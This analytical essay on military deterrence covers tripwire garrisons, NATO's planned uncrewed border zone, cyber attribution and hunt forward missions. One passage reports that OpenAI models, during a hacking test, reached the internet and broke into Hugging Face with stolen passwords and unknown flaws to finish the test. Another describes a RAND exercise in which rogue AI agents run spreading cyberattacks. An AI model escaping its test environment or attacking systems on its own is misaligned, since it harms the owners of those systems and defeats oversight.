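Korea is the closest historical comparison, because the same two leaders discussed the same invasion twice. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an attack on the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and he estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused, and the American troops were one of his main reasons.

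By that September the United States had withdrawn most of them, and North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained. American officials recognized that they were leaving only a tripwire. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion after Kim assured him that it would be over in days. Stalin insisted on speed and secrecy to give the Americans no time to organize a defence.

In the meantime, the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had given a speech that seemed to place South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Some historians think the speech persuaded Stalin that Washington would not fight. But Soviet and Chinese officials privately called it a smokescreen, and Stalin kept worrying about American intervention after hearing of it. He seems to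 have doubted that the Americans could arrive in time more than that they would come at all. They arrived within days, and North Korea did not win quickly.

Someone who agrees with Schelling can reply that an attacker does not have to destroy a few hundred advisers scattered around a country, as it would a garrison. The Korean case is therefore better evidence that large forces deter than that small, well-placed forces fail to deter.

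The argument about Belgium in 1914 is more speculative. Germany planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, which required capturing the fortress city of Liège almost at once. The Belgian chief of staff thought Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had about 25,000 when the Germans attacked. German generals largely assumed that Britain would join the war, but too late to save Belgium or France. A token British force would only have confirmed what they already expected, but a large one at Liège might have wrecked the timetable on which the plan depended. Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed the original plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the British army was there.

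Britain could not easily have sent such a force, because Belgium was neutral. The argument also holds only if the generals' view of British intervention counted for more than that of Germany's civilian leaders. Still, it shows how a tripwire can fail even if it makes intervention certain, because an attacker may already expect the guarantor to fight and attack anyway, thinking it can win first.

Documents that became available after Schelling wrote suggest that neither Stalin nor Nikita Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin. In 1961 Soviet and East German leaders were trying to stop refugees from leaving. They discussed closing the border and how the West might respond, but not an invasion. If there was no plan to invade, the garrison may get credit for preventing an attack that would never have happened.

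The absence of invasion discussions in the Soviet archives is weaker evidence against the garrison's deterrent effect than it looks, because officials would have had no reason to discuss an invasion if the garrison made one obviously too dangerous. The archives rule out that Soviet leaders prepared to take West Berlin and then backed down, but they can't show what those leaders would have considered if the city had been undefended.

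During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials saw that the deaths of American soldiers might drag the United States into a war it did not want, so they took steps to make such deaths less likely. They evidently thought that Schelling's mechanism could work.

### What Americans say they would support

Surveys can test the claim that a tripwire works through public opinion. In an online experiment reported in Good Authority, the political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave showed 1,200 people five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and asked about American intervention. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios.

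| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support for intervention (percentage points, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the victim's country | No troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops there | No troops | +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
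| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand American casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The three-point rise is the effect of having troops present who could be drawn into the fighting. Nobody in these scenarios had attacked them, so the experiment did not test Schelling's central claim about deaths.

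In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Ward and Musgrave ran two experiments in which respondents read about attacks on American troops abroad. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers suggested a desire for revenge more than concern for the country's reputation. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), they used two kinds of survey experiment and concluded that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume. The results agree, but they come from the same two researchers and should not count as independent confirmation.

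A separate survey found a similar number but suggests a different explanation. Researchers asked 2,000 Americans and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on an American aircraft carrier near an allied country, according to an essay republished by Vandenbroeck. Half read that the attack killed 250 sailors, and half that it killed nobody. Support for a counterstrike was 57 percent among those who read about deaths and 51 percent among those who did not, with a margin of error of three points. Only 36 percent of the public said revenge was a very important reason for their choice, and reputation seemed to matter more.

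Deaths appear to add a few points to support, which depends mostly on other things. Those few points could still decide a close argument in Washington. But the largest effects in Ward and Musgrave's experiment came from the chance of winning and the expected losses. If voters think this way, a force that makes the war easier to win may do more to bring a guarantor into it than one that can only suffer casualties.

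These surveys all measure opinion in the guarantor's country, not what an attacker believes about it. A government in Moscow or Pyongyang that shares Schelling's view of American anger would be deterred by a tripwire even if the surveys are accurate.

### What a destroyed drone commits its owner to

The simplest argument against replacing soldiers with machines follows from Schelling's argument that a garrison commits its home state to fight because its members would die. If he is right, a garrison of drones commits that state much less. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared air strikes and then cancelled them, saying the likely Iranian deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

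In the carrier survey, however, about half of the respondents supported a counterstrike even though the attack had killed nobody. This suggests that an attack on a valuable object under the national flag can provoke a demand for retaliation. But a carrier has thousands of people aboard and is a symbol of national power. The loss of 40 small drones in a Latvian forest seems unlikely to provoke the same reaction.

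The opposing argument is that drones can deter an attack if they are able to stop it, even if losing them matters less than losing soldiers. The historical cases suggest that attackers worry about how fast they can win. A guarantor that can't afford to station an armoured division in a small country may be able to afford thousands of cheap drones and the sensors to direct them. If these destroy an invader's vehicles in the first hours, they prevent the quick victory that makes a fait accompli tempting.

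Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg argue in *Rethinking Reassurance* that a small American garrison may lack credibility. Allies may fear that a president who dislikes foreign wars will withdraw it in a crisis, or do nothing if its members die. Armed drones and ships with air defence missiles put few Americans at risk, so a president has less reason to withdraw them and fewer reservations about firing them. In interviews for the paper, many former senior officials from the Baltic states said they wanted weapons that would counter Russian airpower and strengthen their own forces, though they also valued the presence of Americans who would share the danger. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg still regard a permanent American base as the best signal, but one that is politically hard to obtain.

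Their argument is sound within its limits, but it does not separate two promises. A patron can promise to use the weapons stationed on the border, and it can promise to widen the war if those weapons fail. Low risk to the patron makes the first promise easier to believe but does little for the second. If the attacker thinks a response is 90 percent likely and would inflict a loss of 10 units, its expected loss is 9. If it thinks a response is only 30 percent likely but would inflict a loss of 40, its expected loss is 12. Drones make up for the smaller expected loss only if they also reduce what the attacker can gain.

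A tripwire has to belong to the state whose entry into the war it is meant to ensure, so it matters who owns the drones. If the patron gives them to its ally, they may block an attack just as well, but the attacker can destroy all of them without touching anything that belongs to the patron.

### RAND's war game

In an early attempt to study these questions, RAND ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players handled a conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and they used those systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve to the other side. The researchers then examined how the players interpreted each other's moves and where the fighting escalated unintentionally.

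Researchers concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings can be true because an enemy and an ally can judge the same deployment differently. An ally may be satisfied that its patron still has forces in the country, while an enemy considers what will happen if it attacks them.

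The game also produced inadvertent escalation, which the researchers attributed to the speed of the autonomous systems. A human garrison reacts more slowly, and its commander can hold fire, telephone a superior or let a stray aircraft pass. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate. If they are right, an uncrewed force could be more likely to start the shooting, even if its loss is less provocative.

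RAND called the study exploratory. A single game can show that a chain of events makes sense to the people playing it, but not how often it would occur. Players who expect machines to be risky may act on that expectation. The game also predates the mass use of drones in Ukraine, which has given officers a much better idea of what such weapons can do.

Reassuring allies is different from deterring their enemies. Sukin and Lanoszka (2024), in *Credibility in crises*, surveyed people in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They compared military deployments, summit meetings, economic sanctions and public statements as ways for the United States to reassure its allies. Respondents favoured sanctions and statements over deployments and summits, partly because sanctions and statements carry less risk of escalation.

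### NATO's uncrewed zone

NATO has already moved away from relying on a tripwire in eastern Europe. In 2016 it decided to send one multinational battalion to each of the Baltic states and to Poland. According to Janes' *Ukraine conflict*, the idea was that Russia would hesitate to attack soldiers from so many countries at once. In June 2022, with Russian forces fighting across Ukraine, a senior allied official told reporters that this strategy was inadequate and that the first fight had to be the most important. By then NATO had doubled the number of battalions to eight.

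The newer plan is the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. In January 2026 Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, of NATO's land command, told a German newspaper that the alliance wanted an AI-assisted "automated zone" along its borders with Russia. AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026) reports that sensors would detect enemy forces and activate defences such as drones and semi-autonomous combat vehicles. A "hot zone" for traditional combat would lie behind this buffer. *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026) reports that NATO also intends to store far more weapons in the border states and hopes to complete the plan by the end of 2027.

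C4ISRNET (2026) gave a fuller account in May, from an exercise in Latvia. Brigadier General Chris Gent, also of the land command, described a strip in which machines would take the risks and losses before either side suffered casualties. Its width will depend on the terrain. The comparable area in parts of Ukraine, where drones and artillery quickly destroy almost anything that moves, extends 15 kilometres or more from the front line. Gent cited reports that Ukrainian forces had captured a position in April using only uncrewed systems.

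The zone is one part of a larger defence. Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, said that detecting and striking an attacker at once would create a "day zero problem" for Russia. Anti-tank ditches and other barriers would slow the advance, and long-range artillery would hit targets farther back. Estonia has bought additional rocket launchers with a range of 290 kilometres. Estonia also wants to keep Russian soldiers off its territory, so the area of heaviest fighting could lie on the Russian side of the border. Murray said that NATO's logic had moved from the tripwire to deterrence by punishment and denial.

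The initiative's economics matter as much as its technology. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes it as a way to offset Russia's numbers with cheap weapons that NATO can afford to lose. Russia currently has the advantage because allies often have to shoot down a cheap drone with a much more expensive missile. An uncrewed zone therefore deters only while NATO can replace its losses. Russia can send its own machines to exhaust the defences before it risks any soldiers. Gent acknowledged that much would depend on how many systems each side had and how good the countermeasures were.

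Much of the plan is unfinished. *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that the land command expects an initial ability to counter drones in 2027. The first group is eight countries, from Finland to Bulgaria. A Greek summary, myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*, describes a trial in Romania in which five specialists took about four days to connect three different sensors to the national control centre. The trial is encouraging for a data network, but stopping an armoured division would require far more than connecting sensors.

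Humans may still decide when an uncrewed system fires. NATO tested AI for targeting in Latvia in late October, and IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that the programme would keep human authority over engagements while cutting the delay between information and decision by more than half. The planners also want a sensor in one country to be able to trigger a weapon in another. Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*, reported in May that the alliance hoped to try this between at least two members by the end of the year. Allies still have different rules about whether an autonomous sensor may fire a weapon.

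If the zone works as intended, it answers the objection that an attacker can present NATO with a fait accompli, but it does much less to deter a small test of the alliance's will. Murray thought the hardest case would be a Russian gamble with limited forces, taking a little territory in the hope that NATO would not react. In a strip without people, an attacker could begin by destroying some sensors and drones, killing nobody, and then wait to see what the allies did. The absence of deaths would make an accident easier to contain, but it would also make this kind of probing less risky for the attacker.

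For this reason the soldiers behind the buffer still matter. *Counter-drone crucible*, a US military account from DVIDS, mentions more than 8,000 troops from eight nations practising the concept in Lithuania. NATO has kept its tripwire but moved it back behind machines that can fight, so an invader who got through them would still meet troops from several allied countries.

### American forces in Europe

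The United States is reconsidering how many soldiers it will keep in Europe. According to RUSI's *NATO 3.0*, Washington announced in May 2026 that it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany and cancel plans to deploy a long-range missile battalion there. A few weeks later it cancelled a rotation of 4,000 personnel to eastern Europe. It also told allies that it would assign fewer fighter jets, bombers, surveillance aircraft and ships to NATO. In June the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of the remaining forces.

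In CSIS's *Drone Substitutes*, Benjamin Jensen proposes that the US Army replace large infantry and armoured formations in Europe with drone units, many of them drawn from the reserves. Long-endurance drones would watch the border and carry missiles or jamming equipment, while smaller battalions would launch drone swarms against an advancing force. The units would rotate through the Baltic states and connect to allied command networks, so that the army could respond quickly without expensive permanent garrisons.

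Jensen defines a substitute as something that can replace another force's operational effect. The proposal is reasonable by that standard, but an armoured brigade with its barracks, schools and families also has a political effect that a drone unit doesn't reproduce. The brigade is hard to remove quickly, and everyone can see it. A rotating unit can fail to arrive, as the cancelled rotation of 4,000 showed.

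RUSI analyst Darya Dolzikova argues that losing advanced weapons does more harm than losing troops. A tripwire doesn't need a large ground force, and by June the withdrawals had been relatively small. The missile battalion would have let NATO strike valuable targets deep inside Russia without using nuclear weapons. Without such options, Russia may think that Europe would have to choose between a slow defeat and a British or French nuclear strike, and that Europe would be more likely to accept defeat. Ward and Musgrave's survey also suggests that a tripwire can be small, since a few thousand troops raised support for intervention as much as tens of thousands did.

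By November, allies who had feared losing as many as 25,000 of roughly 80,000 American troops expected to lose about 5,000, mostly from Germany, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). Its sources said the expected cuts had shrunk because Washington was pleased with higher European defence spending and because the Pentagon had realized how much it depended on European bases for the war against Iran. A guarantor that needs an ally's bases for its own purposes is less likely to abandon that ally, although it may also move the forces there to another war.

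Congress has barred the Pentagon from cutting US troops in Europe below 76,000 unless it consults allies and analyses the risks. A cut of 5,000 from about 80,000 would bring the total very close to that limit. The eastern border may even gain troops. Știrile ProTV's *SUA și-ar putea reduce prezența militară în Europa* reports that the Polish defence minister said the Pentagon had agreed to a permanent American base in Poland, though the White House had not yet confirmed this.

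Nobody outside the administration knows the final figure. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 1 December that the results of the review would come soon, but Tiền Phong's *Mỹ muốn đẩy nhanh quá trình chuyển đổi sang NATO 3.0* (2026) cites a report that Washington has postponed the announcement until 2027. NATO also hopes to have the first parts of its uncrewed zone in operation that year. If American units leave before the machines are ready, the border states will for a time have less protection from both troops and machines.

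## Protecting networks compared with protecting territory

To protect an ally's land, an outside power can station soldiers or machines where an invasion would come, but it can't do the same for the ally's computer networks, which have no border to defend. An attacker can reach an Estonian power company through a rented server in Brazil, using a software flaw that may also exist in the outside power's own utilities. The outside power therefore has to threaten punishment, sometimes without knowing who the attacker is.

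| Question | Territory | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a visible line to cross? | Usually a border, which sensors and satellites can watch | No. Spies enter networks constantly, and a spy's access can also serve for sabotage |
| Can the victim undo the loss? | Only by retaking the land or negotiating for it | Usually, by repairing the systems, though stolen secrets and lives stay lost |
| How soon does the victim notice? | Within hours | Sometimes only after years |
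| Does the victim know the attacker? | Usually at once | Often only after a long investigation |
| Can the defender show its weapon? | Yes, in exercises and deployments | Only by revealing a flaw that the target will then repair |
| What can the outsider lose? | The forces it sends and, against a strong enemy, its own cities | Essential services at home, if the attacker is already inside its networks |

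Much of the difficulty comes from a state entering another's systems and keeping its access for later sabotage. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, RUSI, 2025) calls this pre-positioning. Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon have reportedly done it in American communications, transport, energy and water systems. American agencies said in 2024 that the group had kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years. The United States has reportedly placed tools of its own in the Russian power grid.

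An army that camped inside a neighbour's border for five years would already have started a war. When an intruder instead gains access to a country's networks so that it can damage them later, which is called pre-positioning, governments mostly respond by naming the intruder and repairing the networks. A guarantor could threaten to punish the intrusion itself, but an attacker would have reason to doubt the threat if the guarantor also breaks into other countries' networks. If the guarantor threatens to punish only damage, the attacker can finish its preparations without being punished.

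Digital damage is usually easier to reverse than an occupation. In December 2015 hackers linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Hurel and Mott think victims should eventually be able to repair even large disruptions, and doubt that a cyberattack would do as much harm as a catastrophic physical attack. Easier recovery limits what the attacker gains, but gives an outsider less reason to go to war. If a cyberattack accompanies an invasion, however, a six-hour blackout that delays reinforcements could help an army take a province, and restoring the power would not reverse that loss.

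A guarantor also has trouble proving that it can retaliate in kind. A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw in the target's software, and revealing the weapon in advance may let the target fix that flaw. Some attackers prove their ability after an attack instead. Predatory Sparrow, a group linked to Israel, has disrupted Iranian petrol stations and steel companies and published screenshots as evidence, though it may lose the access it used. A guarantor can avoid the problem by threatening sanctions or air strikes, which is called cross-domain deterrence. The target can see the aircraft but may doubt that the guarantor would use them in response to a blackout that killed nobody.

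The outsider's exposure to attack can make it more or less willing to respond. If it runs the same software as its ally, an attack on the ally suggests that its own networks may be vulnerable, so it has a direct interest in helping. But an attacker that could shut down the outsider's water supply can threaten to do so if the outsider intervenes. Fear of disruption at home mainly discourages retaliation, so the shared interest is still a good reason for the outsider to exchange technical information and repair systems with its ally.

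### Attribution and the attack condition

In the attack condition, R is the chance of a response. For cyberattacks, it helps to write R as p × q, where p is the probability that the guarantor identifies the attacker well enough to justify a response, and q is the probability that it then punishes the attacker. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, R is 0.3.

With the earlier figures of 10 for the attacker's gain and 40 for its loss, the threshold is 0.20, so a 0.3 chance of punishment is enough to deter. The attacker's expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If the guarantor will impose only sanctions that inflict a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 10/20, or 0.50. The expected payoff becomes 7 − 3 = 4, so the attack is worthwhile. Without a harsher punishment or a greater willingness to punish, the guarantor would have to raise p above 0.83 to deter the attack.

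Even this calculation overstates how well mild punishments deter, because sanctions do not return stolen weapon designs or undo a blackout. The higher threshold of B/C therefore applies. The heavy punishment still deters, since its probability of 0.3 exceeds 10/40. The light one does not deter even if it is certain, because the attacker gains 10 and loses 10.

The victim has to recognize an attack before anyone can identify the attacker. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the office of NATO's chief scientist and the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, warns that military systems containing AI may become so complex that foreign interference looks like an ordinary malfunction. If the victim has only a 60 percent chance of telling the difference, R falls from 0.30 to 0.18, which makes the attack worthwhile for the attacker even against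 the heavy punishment.

AI could also make p smaller. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compares cyberattacks with nuclear attacks, which can be traced using satellites and the analysis of radioactive debris. The paper suggests that AI could help attackers develop weapons that are hard to trace, or produce disinformation that hides who was responsible. Hurel and Mott think that investigators have become faster and more precise. Both trends are possible at once. Investigators often recognize hackers by their habits, and software that wrote new code for each attack would leave fewer habits to recognize.

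The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how many suspects there can be in a cyberattack. Hurel and Mott report allegations that state-linked hackers and volunteers flooded websites with traffic and targeted infrastructure and senior officials' phones. Some of this activity may have come from other countries. A government that traced an attack to the enemy's territory would still not know whether the enemy's leaders had ordered it.

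The suspects now include AI models that no government is directing, as in the reported intrusion into an Australian government website. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They did this to complete the test, combining stolen passwords with previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident in July 2026, but a government close to war might blame its enemy before any such disclosure.

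RAND had already run an exercise on a similar problem. Over two months from spring 2025, four groups of participants went through the same two-hour scenario, playing senior American officials advising the president. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and the players did not know whether China, terrorists, an AI acting on its own or someone else was responsible.

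Their preferred response depended almost entirely on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was an AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

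The players didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and this inclined them toward more aggressive responses. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading. Many doubted that the United States could respond effectively.

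Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND designed the scenario to include a loss of control over AI, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such a loss is. It is useful because it shows that a wrong attribution would punish an innocent party and could also drive away the government whose help the victim most needed. An outside power deciding whether to join a war faces the same risk, with less access to the evidence than the victim has.

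### When a cyberattack triggers a defence treaty

In spring 2007, during a quarrel with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, floods of internet traffic blocked the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries. Estonia was a NATO member, but the alliance had never decided whether its mutual defence promise covered such attacks.

The United States and Australia were the first to extend a defence treaty to cyberspace. In September 2011 their ministers applied the 1951 ANZUS pact to cyberattacks that threatened either country's territorial integrity, political independence or security. After such an attack the two governments would consult and decide what to do. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found that democracies tend to prefer limited promises of this kind.

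NATO followed in September 2014, when its leaders declared at a summit in Wales that cyber defence was part of collective defence. They said the alliance's council would decide case by case whether a cyberattack triggered Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. The United States and Japan agreed in April 2019 that a cyberattack could, in some circumstances, count as an armed attack under their security treaty, and that they would also decide this case by case. In 2023 the United States and South Korea agreed to discuss how their treaty applied to cyberspace. Defence guidelines issued the same year by the United States and the Philippines listed cyberspace among the places where threats might arise.

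None of these statements includes a number of deaths or a length of blackout that would be enough. Governments would find it difficult to agree on thresholds because they do not agree on when a cyberattack becomes a use of force under international law. A vague promise also lets a member stay out of a war it does not want, as Reiter found with alliance treaties generally.

A vague threat may also deter better than a precise one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Rivals seem unwilling to test this, and no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. With a precise line, an attacker knows what it can safely do. If an alliance promised to respond whenever a cyberattack killed more than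 100 people, an attacker could expect to kill 40 without any response. If the line were vague and the attacker put the chance of a response at 25 percent, it would be deterred as long as its threshold for holding back was 20 percent.

But vagueness can weaken the threat against the worst attacks. An attacker planning to kill 200 people might put the chance of a response at 60 percent under a clear promise and 15 percent under a vague one, and the vague promise would then fail to deter the attack. The sceptics whom Hurel and Mott describe also think that attackers exploit unclear limits by trying small attacks to see what they can get away with.

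The American grid is weak evidence for either side, because a rival would have little reason to black out the United States except in a war. Russian hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Ukraine had no ally bound to defend it, which fits the argument that security guarantees deter attacks. But Russia was already at war with Ukraine, so it had much more reason to attack.

Albania came closest to testing NATO's promise. In July 2022 Iranian hackers shut down many of its government's online services. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but instead cut diplomatic relations with Iran. The United States publicly blamed Iran and imposed sanctions. In the attack condition, q was high for sanctions and close to zero for military action, while p was already close to 1, so better attribution would have added little.

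Hurel and Mott recommend balancing ambiguity with believable signals about where the limits are, and responding faster to attacks short of war. The two numerical examples suggest that an alliance can strike this balance by stating clearly that it will respond to a cyberattack that kills many people, and staying vague about anything less. Attackers would then have less reason to doubt the response to a catastrophic attack, though they would have to guess about smaller ones.

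### Public support for aiding an ally after a cyberattack

Survey experiments suggest that Americans partly extend alliance promises to cyberspace. In *New Questions for an Old Alliance* (2022), Lindsey Guenther and Paul Musgrave asked Americans about hypothetical Russian cyberattacks on a NATO member. A treaty commitment made respondents significantly more willing to help, especially if people had died. They were less willing if they feared further retaliation or if the target was civilian.

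An experiment with 1,424 Americans in December 2022 covered more allies. Each respondent read about a destructive cyberattack, either by Russia on the United Kingdom or by China on Japan. Half read that the United States and the victim had promised to defend each other, and half read that more than 100 people had died. Respondents rated their support for retaliation on a six-point scale, after a warning that the attacker might strike back at the United States in the same way.

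Average support was lukewarm, at 3.37 for a retaliatory cyberattack and 3.26 for a conventional military operation. Reminding respondents of the treaty increased support for cyber retaliation but had no significant effect on support for conventional retaliation. Respondents were more willing to launch a cyberattack for Britain against Russia than for Japan against China. The deaths made no significant difference, contrary to Guenther and Musgrave's result.

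People who knew more about cybersecurity responded differently. The reminder made them more supportive of both kinds of retaliation, and they distinguished less between Europe and Asia. But deaths made them less willing to retaliate by cyberattack, which nearly cancelled the reminder's effect. They may have thought a cyberattack that killed 100 people was implausible, or been more afraid of what would follow. Officials probably resemble these respondents more than they resemble the general public, which should slightly reassure allies who depend on American promises.

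The experiment probably understates the effect of a treaty, because many respondents would have known without a reminder that Britain and Japan were allies. It also changed the attacker and the victim together, so nobody can tell whether respondents cared more about Britain or were more willing to confront Russia.

These respondents all knew who the attacker was. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) describes an experiment in which the attacker's identity could be uncertain. In it, 2,025 Americans chose among responses to hypothetical cyberattacks. The attacks differed in several ways, including how sure investigators were of the culprit. The less certain the attribution, the less respondents supported retaliation. But they were more forgiving of a friendly country and gave a rival less benefit of the doubt. Their party allegiance also affected how they judged the suspect.

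This means p and q are linked. Weak evidence makes the guarantor less likely to find the attacker, and also less likely to act when it thinks it has. Treating the two as separate therefore overstates R for an attacker that can leave some doubt about its identity. Conversely, a third country or a group of hackers might frame a state the public already distrusts, and less evidence might then be enough to prompt a response against the wrong government.

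### Hunt forward missions

Guarantors can also send people to protect an ally's networks. US Cyber Command does this through hunt forward missions, in which American specialists travel to another country at its invitation and search networks its government has chosen. They work with local staff to look for intruders that ordinary security software has missed, then share what they learn about the intruders' methods with the host, other governments and private companies.

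*米国サイバー軍の「ハントフォワード作戦（Hunt Forward Operations）」（2018年～2025年）*, by 瀬戸 (Seto) of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, is the fullest public record of these missions. It draws on seven years of official statements, budgets and press reports. Cyber Command carried out five missions in three countries in 2018 and 22 missions in 17 countries in 2023. By April 2025, it had carried out more than 85 missions in more than 30 countries.

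The first hosts were Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine, all of which had suffered Russian cyberattacks or interference. The Americans wanted to learn about Russian methods before their congressional elections that November. Intelligence remains one of the main reasons for choosing a host. The general President Trump nominated in 2025 to lead the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that missions in Latin America had looked for Chinese hackers.

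A typical team has about ten people and stays for around three months. Its equipment has to fit in carry-on luggage. Teams examine only a few important networks. In September 2023, after 50 missions, Cyber Command put the total at just over 75 networks.

Only nine host countries have been officially named, eight of them in Europe. This secrecy limits a mission's value as a signal. An attacker may notice that it has lost access to a ministry's computers, but voters and rival governments can't draw conclusions from a deployment they have never heard of.

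Some of what the teams do is deterrence by denial. They remove intruders from the networks they search, and publishing the intruders' tools can make those tools less useful against other targets. Hurel and Mott doubt that the effect lasts, because an attacker that loses one way in will look for another. Seto found that Cyber Command measures its success by the number of missions, networks and malware samples, and by praise from its hosts, none of which shows whether anyone decided against an attack.

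Hunt missions commit the sender much less than a garrison does, because the team can leave before the fighting reaches it. The largest mission went to Ukraine in December 2021 and grew to nearly 40 people. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the team left and continued to help from outside the country. This was sensible, since its members could do much of their work remotely, but a tripwire force is meant to stay where an attack would hit it.

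A 2023 mission in Latvia came closer to combining the two. Canadian and American teams searched different Latvian networks at the same time and shared their findings, while Canada also had soldiers in the country as part of NATO's forward forces. The searches made some Latvian networks harder to attack. The soldiers' presence made Canada's involvement in a war likely, and it would have had the same political effect without the searches.

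The missions may help deterrence most by improving attribution. A team that has studied an intruder's code and habits before a crisis should be able to identify that intruder sooner during the crisis. If this raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, with q still at 0.6, R would rise from 0.30 to 0.48. That would be well above the threshold for a punishment of 40, but just short of the 0.50 needed for a punishment of 10.

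Hunt forward operations also reassure allies. RUSI's *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning* describes them as a practical sign of solidarity, and notes that hosts must trust the visitors enough to let them into sensitive systems. It proposes that Britain, which has run a few such missions, also use them to prepare offensive cyber operations. Planners would join the teams and draw up options for ministers to approve later. Britain would need the host's agreement before using anything found on the host's networks for this purpose.

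This would make a threat of punishment more believable, since the sender would have better access to its enemy's systems, but it could also make the host a target. A government that invited foreign specialists to remove spies from its foreign ministry might find its networks used as a base for attacks on a neighbour. RUSI recognizes the risk and recommends a few close partnerships rather than the many hosts the United States has. Even a formal right of refusal might be hard for a small country to use against the ally it relies on for protection.

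### AI infrastructure as a target

AI depends on both networks and territory. A model is a file that someone can steal or corrupt, but it runs on computers in buildings that need electricity, cooling and cables. The Atlantic Council's study lists attacks on every part of the system, from poisoned training data and stolen models to blinded sensors and damaged data centres. It describes people as the weakest part, because they can be deceived and may lose skills they have delegated to machines.

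The study's workshop in Washington considered how NATO should answer a mass attack by AI-guided drones in the Baltic region. Participants ranked the responses by how likely each was to escalate the fighting. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming the drones' signals, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations, and weapons such as lasers. They considered it unacceptable to use a nuclear explosion over NATO territory to disable the drones' electronics.

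The Atlantic Council concluded that the use of AI does not by itself make a nuclear response more likely. The response depends on what the attack hits, how much it destroys and how many people it kills. AI adds risk indirectly, through speed, uncertainty and more opportunities for human error. The Council based this judgement on interviews, scenarios and one off-the-record workshop, so it is informed opinion about how officials would react and has not been checked against a real crisis. It fits the Albanian case, in which a serious cyberattack that did no comparable physical damage led to a diplomatic response.

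If physical effects matter most, bombing a data centre resembles an attack on territory much more than an attack on a network. The damage is visible, the missile's launch point can be traced, and people may die. A guarantor could include the building in an ordinary defence promise. Corrupting a model inside that building would again raise all the problems of detection and attribution, even if it did more military harm.

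The status of such targets is still unclear. Generous and colleagues ask how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and their scientists become lawful targets when an army uses their work. They expect the answer to depend on how much the army relies on the AI. They recommend that governments agree on rules in advance, even imperfect ones. One difficulty is that a single data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and a targeting system at once, possibly for several countries.

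### Threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects

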